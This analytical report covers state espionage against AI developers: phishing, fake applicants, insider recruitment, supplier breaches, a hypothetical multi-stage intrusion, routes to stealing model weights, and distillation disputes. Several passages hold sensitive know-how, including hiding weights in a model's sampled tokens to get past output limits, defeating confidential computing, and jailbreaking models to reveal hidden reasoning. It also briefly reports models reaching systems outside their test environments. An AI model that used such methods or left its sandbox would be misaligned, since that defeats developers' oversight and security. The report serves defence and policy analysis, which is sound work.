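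The evidence of state links in the AI cases is weaker than the headlines suggested. Prosecutors have described ambitions and contacts, but no government payments comparable to those alleged in an older case at Twitter. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia, and prosecutors said he had received hundreds of thousands of dollars for private information about critics of the kingdom. An insider at an AI company may instead act in the hope of pleasing a government that does not know about him.

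These cases involve only people who were caught, and some of them were careless. Ding advertised his company from a stage, and Alfozan allegedly left a recorder in a bag with his own identity card. A professional intelligence officer would have warned them against both. Some cases also stay out of public view, because a company that discovers a leak can quietly dismiss the employee and avoid a trial that would expose its security failures. The known cases may also overrepresent foreign staff. Some US officials regard the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies as a security weakness, and investigators who look hardest at foreign staff will find more cases among them.

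Security consultants assume that undetected cases outnumber known ones. Randy Watt, who runs a firm that sells threat assessments, told the *Wall Street Journal*, "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." Taken literally, this means companies catch about one insider in seven. Nobody has measured the actual share, and the estimated total depends on it. Two known cases would imply roughly 14 insiders at Watt's rate, four if companies catch half, and 40 if they catch one in twenty.

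The known cases of tampering are probably even less typical. Users noticed the May change to Grok because it brought up South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. An insider who wanted lasting influence would choose a change that almost nobody would find by accident.

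## How do state-backed attackers reach AI developers?

A foreign intelligence service can try to reach an AI developer by deceiving an employee, getting its own person hired, recruiting someone who already works there, or going through a trusted supplier. Most publicly described attempts failed, and investigators have firmly tied few of them to a government.

### Phishing

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful file or giving up a password. In May 2024, someone posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help emailed a small number of OpenAI employees. OpenAI describes the attack in *SweetSpecter* (2024), named after the group it blames. Anyone who opened the attachment would have seen a document listing plausible ChatGPT error messages while a program called SugarGh0st started in the background. SugarGh0st is a remote access trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of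 the computer, and it would have let the attackers run commands, take screenshots and copy files.

Proofpoint, which sells email security, had already described the campaign in its *Security Brief* without naming OpenAI. It counted fewer than ten targets, all of whom seemed to have a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation. The sender wanted an introduction to "technical personnel", and Proofpoint thought the likely aim was to obtain unpublished information about generative AI.

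OpenAI heard about the emails from an outside source, contacted the targeted employees, and found that its existing controls had kept the messages out of their corporate inboxes. But the attackers had also written to personal accounts, which an employer's filters don't normally cover.

The link to China is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Security researchers at Cisco Talos, who first reported on SugarGh0st in 2023, thought its operators worked in Chinese. Proofpoint found the same traces of the language in earlier campaigns but no stronger evidence, and said it could not attribute the campaigns with high confidence to a specific state objective. OpenAI referred only to a "suspected China-based adversary". Neither language nor location shows who pays the operators. The group's earlier targets suggest state backing more strongly, because they included a South Asian government organisation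 and an international media organisation, whose information would interest spies more than thieves.

Proofpoint also noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 on American plans to limit Chinese access to generative AI. The coincidence adds little to the evidence, because the attackers had almost certainly prepared the malicious files before the report came out. The files first appear in Proofpoint's records on the day of the report.

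The attackers used a free email account and a customised version of an old, widely available trojan. This looks like an OC2 operation on RAND's scale, regardless of who was behind it. A state has little reason to use a zero-day on a target that might open an attachment, so OpenAI's success in blocking these emails is weak evidence of how it would fare against an OC4 operation.

The same group had been using ChatGPT. OpenAI found and banned a cluster of accounts on the infrastructure behind the emails. Their users had asked about known software flaws, topics that would interest government employees, and attachment names that would get past filters, and had requested variations on a job recruitment message. OpenAI concluded that they had learned nothing they couldn't have found elsewhere. Few phishing victims see what the attackers typed while preparing, and OpenAI would not have seen it if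 the group had run a downloadable model on its own machines.

### Applicants under false names

The later public cases mostly involve people and suppliers. Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

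Companies fill such filings with things that might go wrong, and Anthropic's has about 94 pages of them. A statement that something has already happened deserves more weight, because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors about its past. But the sentence leaves open who sent the applicants and whether any were hired. Anthropic also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join, though that warning isn't evidence that anyone has done so.

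North Korea is the best-documented source of false applicants in the wider technology industry. According to US prosecutors, North Koreans apply for remote programming jobs under stolen or borrowed American identities. Accomplices in the United States keep the company laptops at home, so the workers appear to log in from within the country. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a firm that trains other companies' staff in security, disclosed that it had hired one of these workers, who had passed four video interviews and a background check. His new laptop began loading malware as soon as he received it. KnowBe4 said it lost no data.

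The scheme mainly earns wages for the North Korean government, so most of the workers are probably not looking for AI secrets. But if an AI developer hired them, they would hold genuine accounts, and their government could give them new instructions at any time. The government could gain this access even if only a few of its thousands of applications succeeded.

### Recruitment and surveillance

Intelligence officers also recruit people who already work for AI developers. They often begin with cultivation, building a friendly relationship over months before asking for anything improper. Elicitation is drawing out information through seemingly ordinary conversation, so the other person may never realise what they have given away.

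The clearest court-tested example comes from aviation. In 2017, Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to give an expenses-paid talk at a Chinese university. Xu later asked him for technical details about the company's engines, but by then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018, an American jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. The attribution is very firm because Xu himself stood trial.

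Nothing comparable exists for AI. The closest case in the headlines concerns Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers train on. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 amid reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer. According to Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal*, American officials reportedly suspected that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her to gather information about Nvidia and perhaps influence its position on selling advanced chips to China. Jensen Huang has since returned to his post.

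US agencies agree on the facts but disagree about what they mean, according to unnamed sources cited in Business Standard's *US officials divided over Chinese spying claims after Jensen Huang's return*. The agencies have intelligence that Alice Huang was in contact with people associated with the ministry. In a classified memo, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, indicated that the ministry had recruited her, potentially as an asset. The FBI assesses that the intelligence does not show her to be a Chinese officer or asset. The CIA sees no clear sign that she held sensitive national security information or passed it on, but it has not ruled out that new evidence could emerge.

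*Love, Not Spying?* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that officials have also told congressional staff they have no evidence that Chinese intelligence directed her to spy on Jensen Huang. China denies the espionage allegations. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised the company's confidential information, though its investigation had barely begun. The affair therefore can't serve as an example of a state recruiting someone close to an AI company, but it does show how hard attribution becomes when the alleged method is a personal relationship. Investigators can compare malware with earlier samples, but contact with an intelligence service has many possible explanations.

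Prosecutors have been more definite about Russia. In November 2026 a grand jury indicted Igor D'iu, a Russian, on a charge of acting as a foreign agent against a Silicon Valley technology and defence company. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent* cites an unnamed source who identified the company as Palantir, whose data-analysis software Ukraine uses in the war. Prosecutors say D'iu photographed employees' screens in a coffee shop near the office and followed one woman by car for nearly 50 kilometres, until she called the police. FBI agents later found ten handwritten addresses, at least five of them linked to employees' homes.

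D'iu's alleged handlers recruited him over Telegram and told him he was working for "the Motherland", according to CBS News' *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm*. They also told him to place his own computer near the company's offices so that they could control it remotely and try to collect information from employees nearby. If this is true, they used him mainly to carry equipment to a place they couldn't reach over the internet.

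A person familiar with the company's thinking told Reuters that the attempted breach had failed. No court has tested the allegations yet. The alleged motive was Palantir's help for Ukraine rather than its AI, but the method would work just as well against AI researchers, who also use coffee shops. Office entry controls don't protect confidential documents that employees read there.

### Suppliers, contractors and exposed systems

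In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a limited set of users under a programme called Project Glasswing. On the day the programme launched, an unauthorised group reportedly reached the model through a third-party contractor's access. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay on how developers protect their internal models, calls this perhaps the most significant of several recent lapses at Anthropic. The essay does not link the group to any state.

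Gaining access to a model is different from stealing it. The unauthorised users could send Mythos Preview questions, but there is no sign in the reporting that they obtained its weights, and Anthropic could end their access by closing the account. Still, a few days with a model that is good at finding software flaws could give a state a stock of zero-days that it keeps after losing access.

Contractors can also weaken a developer's defences by mistake. Anthropic's filing disclosed that four of its models had reached real computer systems outside their testing environments, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported that Anthropic said an outside testing partner had left internet access on despite instructions to disable it. No foreign attacker was involved, but one trying to reach an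 isolated system could exploit a similar mistake by a partner company.

State-backed attackers sometimes don't need to break in, because developers expose material by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally revealed information about Mythos Preview through a badly configured content management system, the software that runs a website. Later that month it mistakenly exposed source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. An intelligence service that continuously watches a developer's public systems can collect such material within minutes, legally and without leaving signs of an attack.

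AI developers also rely on software suppliers, including open-source projects that volunteers often maintain. In December 2022 the team behind PyTorch, one of the main programming libraries for training neural networks, warned that some users had installed a malicious package along with a test version of the library. The package collected files and system details from their machines and sent them out. Someone who claimed responsibility called it security research, and nobody publicly attributed it to a state.

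The standard example of a state using this route comes from outside AI. In 2020 investigators found that intruders had hidden a backdoor in an update from SolarWinds, whose software many organisations use to manage their networks. About 18,000 customers received the update, and the intruders then broke into a much smaller number that interested them, including US government agencies. The US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. Compromising one supplier gave the intruders a choice of many targets, which would have included any AI developer that received the update.

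Criminals also break in through suppliers, and in the first days a defender may not be able to tell them from spies. Criminals usually want money soon, so they lock files, demand a ransom or sell the stolen data, which reveals the break-in, while spies benefit from staying hidden. But criminals also sell access to networks they have broken into, and a state can buy it. A breach that began as crime may therefore turn into espionage without any new break-in for the defender to notice.

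The 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system shows why attribution matters to the response. A hacker took details about the company's technology from employees' discussions. *The New York Times*, which revealed the breach in 2024, reported that he did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff but not the public or the FBI, because they believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They may well have been right, but skilled intelligence services try to look like private individuals. By not telling the FBI, the executives gave up the chance for it to compare the intrusion with others.

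Attackers also exploit flaws in internet-facing systems, and defenders now have less time to respond. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026, a roughly 700-fold drop. Averages like these depend heavily on which flaws the researchers count. Even if the true change is ten times smaller, a company that installs patches once a month will often be too late.

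### Disrupting data centres

A state that wants to slow a rival down could attack the data centres instead. The power and cooling equipment that pre-training chips depend on has conventional control systems, broadly similar to those the Triton malware targeted. Flooding a developer with internet traffic would mostly hurt its customers, because training machines have little need to be reachable from the public internet. A brief power cut would erase the work done since the last checkpoint. Damage to an electrical transformer or a cooling plant could stop training for much longer, since replacements may take months to arrive. Sabotage on this scale is hard to hide, so it is more attractive in a crisis or a war than in ordinary competition.

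### How an operation might combine the routes

In a hypothetical attack, an intelligence service wants the design of a developer's next model, and the weights if it can get them. Its officers begin by reading published papers, job advertisements and staff profiles to work out who does what. They notice a small firm that tests models for the developer. Posing as a recruiter, an officer writes to one of the firm's employees, who opens the attached job description. The attachment gives the service a foothold on the contractor's computer, and the contractor has a genuine account with the developer.

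For several months the intruders only read messages and shared documents that the contractor is entitled to read, at the hours when he normally works. They learn project names, who approves access requests, and which teams are short of people. The developer's monitoring software registers this as the contractor's ordinary work.

Then the intruders get stuck, because the contractor's account can't open anything on the training systems. So the service targets an engineer who, according to the messages, is unhappy and thinking of leaving. A consultancy offers her a well-paid call about industry trends, and the caller asks how large AI teams divide their computing resources. She doesn't think any of her answers are secret. The intruders use them, along with the messages, to write a request for wider access that names the right project. They send it in a busy week, and an administrator approves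 it.

The intruders' next step depends on their aim. They might copy design documents, wait for a finished checkpoint, or seek a version of the model that the developer never meant to release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that developers keep internal versions without the usual safeguards for research and safety testing. A thief who took one of these would not need to remove the safeguards. The intruders might also take nothing and keep their access for use in a crisis.

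The contractor, the engineer and the administrator each saw part of this operation, respectively a job offer, a consulting fee and a routine request. None of them had much reason to report it, and they worked for two different companies. Gekker and colleagues asked their experts to rank the most important tasks in AI security. Sharing threat intelligence and incident reports between developers, industry and government came second, behind a national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage.

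An example with invented numbers shows why patience helps the attacker. Suppose an operation needs four steps, and each attempt at a step works 60 per cent of the time. With one attempt per step, the chance of completing all four is 0.6⁴, or 13 per cent. Suppose instead that the attacker can try each step up to three times, but every attempt carries a 5 per cent risk of exposing the whole operation. The chance of getting through one step is then 0.95 × 0.6 × (1 + 0.38 + 0.38²), or 87 per cent, where 0.38 is the chance that an attempt fails without anyone noticing. The chance of completing all four steps is 57 per cent. If the risk of exposure rises to 30 per cent per attempt, that chance drops to 11 per cent. Better detection therefore removes most of the benefit of trying again, even if no single step becomes harder.

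### Has a state stolen a leading model?

As of late November 2026, no government, court or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a leading AI model. Prosecutors have not accused Ding or Alfozan of taking any. American companies have accused Chinese ones of distillation, which copies a model's abilities by using its answers, without taking its weights.

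A real theft might stay secret because the victim never notices it, or because a government that learns of it by spying on the thief wants to protect its source. Companies have also been slow to disclose much smaller matters. The public learned of OpenAI's 2023 breach more than a year after it happened, and the four escapes from Anthropic's testing environments became public only when the company was preparing to sell shares.

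Developers act as though the danger is real. Anthropic, for example, told investors that it had delayed pre-training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against the theft of weights and other intellectual property. A delay that long can set a company back against its competitors, so it is better evidence than a press statement that the company was concerned. It doesn't show that anyone had tried to steal the weights.

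The lack of publicly known thefts is less reassuring if a theft would probably stay secret. Let p be the probability that someone assigned to a theft having happened before considering the lack of reports, and s the probability that a theft would have stayed secret until now. Their updated probability should be ps / (ps + 1 − p). Someone who started at 30 per cent and thinks that nine thefts in ten would stay secret should drop only to 28 per cent. If they think that only three in ten would stay secret, they should drop to 11 per cent. National security experts told RAND that most top-level state attacks never become public, which would imply a high value of s.

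The distillation campaigns offer a little indirect evidence that the American models' weights are not in general circulation in the companies' home country. If they were, its companies probably would not go to such trouble to copy the models through their answers. The country's intelligence service could still hold a copy without sharing it.

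## How can a finished model be stolen or copied?

Model weights can leak without a spy's involvement. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In early 2023 Meta shared LLaMA with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Both leaks began with people who had received the file legitimately, and neither company could get the copies back.

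A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its file, by training another model on the original's answers. This is called distillation. In 2026, American companies and agencies repeatedly accused Chinese companies of doing it on a huge scale.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, grouped into nine categories. The table gives one example from each category, with RAND's score for its chance of success, from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (over 80 per cent).

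| Category | Routes | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that nobody has updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A backdoor built into a security product | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
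| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Making a prompt trigger the attacker's code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hard-to-reach data and networks | 3 | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a portable device | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Supply chain | 3 | Services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Using leverage over the company itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

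An amateur scores no higher than 3 on any route. An OC3 operation has a better than 80 per cent chance of succeeding on two of the 38 routes, an OC4 operation on nine, and an OC5 operation on 20. A careful developer should defend most routes better than the average company RAND had in mind, but it has to defend all of them better because a thief can choose the weakest.

Nine routes score 1 for every attacker grade up to OC3 but higher for at least one of the two state grades, although RAND counts eight in its text. They include armed break-ins and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from a machine's timing, power use or radio emissions. A developer preparing only for criminals can reasonably put off defending against these routes.

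Most of RAND's experts agreed that there was large uncertainty about the AI-specific attacks. RAND marked all five of these attacks as likely to change quickly. Distillation, one of the five, scored 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3.

### Why the weights have to stay within reach

A finished model would be very hard to steal from a disconnected computer in a vault, but customers couldn't use it there. To answer a question, chips have to combine the user's words with the model's weights, so the weights must be in the chips' memory. A large model has to be split across several chips. If each chip has room for 100 gigabytes (GB), a model of 1 terabyte (TB) needs ten chips, and a service with 10,000 chips is running a thousand complete copies. Encryption protects the weights on a disk or in transit between data centres, but the chips have to decrypt them before they can calculate.

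RAND wants developers to protect a model in five settings: training, research, use inside the company, serving customers online, and installation on a customer's own machines. In the last setting, the developer depends on the customer's security and the honesty of the customer's staff. An employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that Mistral had shared with that customer.

RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for weights to stay on a completely isolated network, except for those in production use. For these, RAND recommends developing a sealed device, similar to the hardware banks use to guard cryptographic keys, with an interface that lets users run the model without reading the weights.

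### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

The size of the file helps defenders somewhat, because a larger file takes longer to copy. A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second carries 10⁹ bits a second, so the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, which is short enough for a thief to finish in one evening after the staff go home.

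Now suppose the company caps outgoing data at 10 GB a day. The same file takes 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 days to send, so security staff have more than three months to notice. The thief can cut this to 50 days by first compressing the model to half a byte per weight, though this usually reduces the model's quality somewhat.

Such a cap is easy to apply to a cluster that only trains models, because it has little reason to send data out, but harder to apply to one that serves customers. If each group of chips produces 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes of text per token, it sends out roughly 3.5 GB a day, well under the cap. But a site with 100 such groups sends out about 350 GB a day of legitimate answers, so its total limit must be at least that high. A thief who used all of that capacity to send out the weights would have them in three days, though customers would notice that their answers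 had stopped. Using only 1 per cent of it would take about 290 days.

RAND's experts disagreed strongly about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate use. The example suggests that each side could be right about a different kind of site. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, since an intruder who controls a server could switch off a limit set in software. A network limit can't stop someone from copying the model onto a portable drive, and 1 TB fits on a device smaller than a thumb, so the SL4 benchmark also bans unauthorised devices.

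### Hiding the weights in ordinary answers

A patient attacker who controls a server could try to stay under the limit by hiding the weights in the model's replies. At each step, a language model assigns probabilities to many possible next tokens and picks one partly at random. The attacker can replace the random choice with one that encodes a few bits of the weights file. The replies still read naturally, and an accomplice posing as a customer can collect and decode them.

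In 2025 Roy Rinberg and colleagues published a way to check for this. A trusted machine repeats the calculation behind a reply, using the same random seed, and compares its tokens with those the customer received. Even without tampering, the tokens don't always match, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The researchers therefore measured how much variation occurs without tampering and flagged tokens outside that range.

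On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the information an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5 per cent of what would otherwise have been possible, slowing the theft more than 200-fold. At that rate, the 100-day transfer would take about 55 years. The false-positive rate was 0.01 per cent, which could still produce many false alarms on a busy service, so the method is better at revealing a pattern across many replies than at proving that a single reply is part of a theft.

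The researchers tested open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for a model with a trillion. The checking machine must also hold its own copy of the weights, so the developer has one more copy to guard. Still, with the test, a developer can tighten a limit on outgoing data without sending customers fewer answers.

### Fewer copies and a second person's approval

Each extra copy of a model gives attackers another chance to steal it. If every copy had an independent 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, a company with ten copies would have about a 10 per cent chance of losing the model, and one with 100 copies about 63 per cent. In practice the risks aren't independent, because one flaw in shared software can expose every copy. The calculation fits stray copies better, such as an old checkpoint on a researcher's machine or a file at a partner company. RAND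 asks developers to keep weights on servers rather than personal devices from SL2 upward, and to track every copy on their networks.

Under two-person approval, the system blocks a sensitive request until a second authorised person agrees. RAND includes this rule in the SL3 benchmark as "multiparty authorization". For example, an engineer who wants to move a checkpoint to another data centre must get a colleague to confirm the purpose and destination. The rule protects against a dishonest employee acting alone and against an outsider with one stolen account. It fails when two people conspire or when the second person approves requests without reading them. Approvers are more likely to scrutinise requests if a company uses the rule for rare events, such as lifting a data limit for one transfer, than if it requires approval fifty times a day.

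RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on limiting access to the low tens of people, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND thinks its copy-resistant interfaces would partly resolve the disagreement by letting many people use a model while few could copy it.

### Encrypted processing and its weak point

These controls still leave the decrypted weights in a server's memory, where an administrator or an intruder with full control might read them. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by keeping a protected area of memory encrypted and decrypting the data only inside the processor. Before the weights arrive, the processor produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies exactly which software it is running. A separate key server checks the signature and releases the decryption key only if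 the software is on an approved list. In principle, even the person who runs the machine can't read the weights.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, and RAND put it in the SL4 benchmark. In mid-2024, RAND considered the technology not yet ready for production but expected it to be feasible soon.

Two teams then showed that someone with physical access could defeat it cheaply. In 2025, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham presented Battering RAM, a small circuit board that sits between the memory and the processor and costs about $50 to build. The board behaves normally while the machine starts up and passes its checks, then silently redirects memory addresses. The researchers used it to break the protections in Intel and AMD server processors that use DDR4, an older type of memory.

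The other team, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, attacked newer DDR5 machines with a method called TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record traffic between the processor and its memory. The encryption was deterministic, meaning the same data at the same address always produced the same scrambled output, and the researchers used these patterns to recover secret keys. Some of those keys sign attestations, so an attacker who steals one can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, including a machine with Nvidia AI chips. A key server would then release the weights' decryption key. Intel and AMD replied that their designs don't promise protection against such physical attacks.

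Neither attack works over the internet, so confidential computing still helps against remote intruders. It offers less protection than it seemed to against a data-centre technician, a tampered delivery or a government that can enter the building. RAND gave OC3 attackers, a group that includes insiders, at most a 20 per cent chance of penetrating physical hardware security, and did not mark that score as likely to change quickly. That estimate now looks too low for an insider who can open the server and follow published work. A developer that uses confidential computing therefore still needs guards, cameras and staff vetting at the data centre.

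### How distillation works

Distillation avoids all of these defences because the copier uses the model's public interface. What RAND calls model extraction also involves querying the model, but it recovers the actual weights. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the complete final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using details that the interface returned along with its answers. One layer is a small part of a model, and providers can withhold those details. No comparable method is publicly known for recovering a whole leading model.

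A company that wants to distil a rival's model, called the teacher, starts with a pre-trained model of its own, the student. It chooses a skill, such as writing software, and has a program generate many thousands of tasks. It sends them to the teacher, collects the answers and discards those that fail a check, for instance because the code doesn't run. Then it trains the student to reproduce the rest. For a question x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces

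L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The loss L is small when the student would probably have written what the teacher wrote. The developer of a model can go further and train a smaller one on the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, which contain more information than the single token a customer sees.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants the US government to act, describes four uses of the teacher: writing training examples, revealing the steps of its reasoning, cleaning errors out of existing data, and grading the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Many American developers hide their models' reasoning to prevent such copying, but users have tricked models into revealing it. Grading may become more important as tasks get harder. A simple program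 can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a student has correctly translated a whole codebase into another programming language.

The student learns the teacher's behaviour on the kinds of task in the data, often including its style. It doesn't receive the teacher's weights, architecture or its developer's techniques. It also doesn't learn skills missing from the data, except where they overlap with skills that are in it. The copier still needs the money and chips for pre-training.

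Safeguards may not carry over either. Anthropic argues that models built through large-scale distillation are unlikely to keep them, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. This makes sense, since a copier who collects useful answers has no reason to collect refusals. But the copier can add safety training afterwards, so the finished model's safety depends on its new developer.

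### Anthropic's claims in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which one busy customer could plausibly make. RAND recommends limiting the number of questions per account from SL3 upwards, but such a limit does little against someone who can open thousands of accounts. CNAS reports that one network of intermediaries ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic closed.

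Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot check these claims against Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, that the exchanges amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of example answers to train its R1 model, and CNAS says that even a third of Lambert's total would be orders of magnitude larger. A third would be only 8 to 21 times as large, and the three companies did not take equal shares. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens,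 less than the R1 dataset. On these figures, the case is much stronger against MiniMax than against DeepSeek, although Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service.

CNAS also argues that well-run companies in a fierce market would not keep distilling if they gained nothing from it. This is a fair point, but it is weak evidence of how much they gain. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for output from a strong model, all the output they collected would have cost roughly $2 million to $6 million, so even a modest improvement would justify the effort. CNAS acknowledges that measuring the gain directly would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

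### The White House and the intelligence agencies

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, sent a memorandum to federal agencies. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, he accused foreign organisations of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking (wording prompts to get around a model's rules) to extract the abilities of American models. He said the government would share information with American developers and help them coordinate their defences. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) called the accused "China-backed", a stronger claim than the memorandum's "principally based in China".

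The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency followed with a joint advisory on 8 September. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises the agencies' accusations against each company.

| Company | Alleged conduct |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
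| Alibaba | Distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Taking reasoning and reinforcement-learning data, and trying to manipulate Claude Code |
| StepFun | Taking reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

According to the agencies, operators bought access through "transfer stations", a grey market of resellers that hides where requests come from. They also used cloud providers and other intermediaries that remove identifying details, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. Some asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to extract reasoning the provider had hidden.

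Each American company sees only part of such a campaign. CNAS points out that a request sent to Claude through Amazon's cloud goes to Amazon, which promises customers not to share their questions and answers with the model's developer. Cloud providers also have less to lose from copying, because they earn money from whichever models customers choose, including those of the accused Chinese companies.

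The agencies went furthest in calling distillation the core of these companies' development work. They criticised DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million, saying it left out the cost of data from malicious distillation. DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure was therefore a poor guide to the full cost of building the model, whether or not DeepSeek distilled other companies' models.

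The agencies were much more cautious about the Chinese state's role, saying that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is weaker than direction or funding. A government that knows about a campaign and protects the company from consequences could be said to shelter it, but the public evidence doesn't establish that this happened. For now, the accusations are against companies and don't show that a state-backed attacker was involved.

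### What China and the companies say

The Chinese embassy dismissed the April memorandum as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. It described the September advisory as a deliberate attack on the development of China's AI industry. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China's progress reflected its own strength in science and technology, and told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026). None of these replies addresses the specific accounts or exchanges.

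None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions. DeepSeek's researchers had already told reviewers of their R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They accepted that the underlying model had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web. Their denial covered only R1 and OpenAI, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's later claims about Claude.

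### Theft, broken terms or normal practice?

Distillation is an ordinary technique. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that major developers routinely distil their own largest models to make cheaper ones, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series. Academics also distil commercial models in their research, and people in the field largely accept this within limits.

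Kratsios makes a similar distinction. In July 2026, when the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, he defended legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation and condemned the "large-scale, covert" kind as stealing, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies whose distillation crosses "the line into IP theft", wording that implies some distillation is not theft.

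The weaker charge is that distillers break a contract. Mahmood testified to a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies distil American models in violation of the developers' terms of service. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. A customer who breaks the rule may lose the account or face a civil claim, but an American company would struggle to enforce such a claim in China.

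Theft is harder to establish in law. In the United States, copyright generally doesn't protect text that a machine wrote without a human author. A model's answers are also hard to claim as trade secrets, because developers sell them to anyone who pays. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate, because the provider tries to withhold it. Critics also see some hypocrisy in the complaint, since American developers trained their models on other people's writing without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

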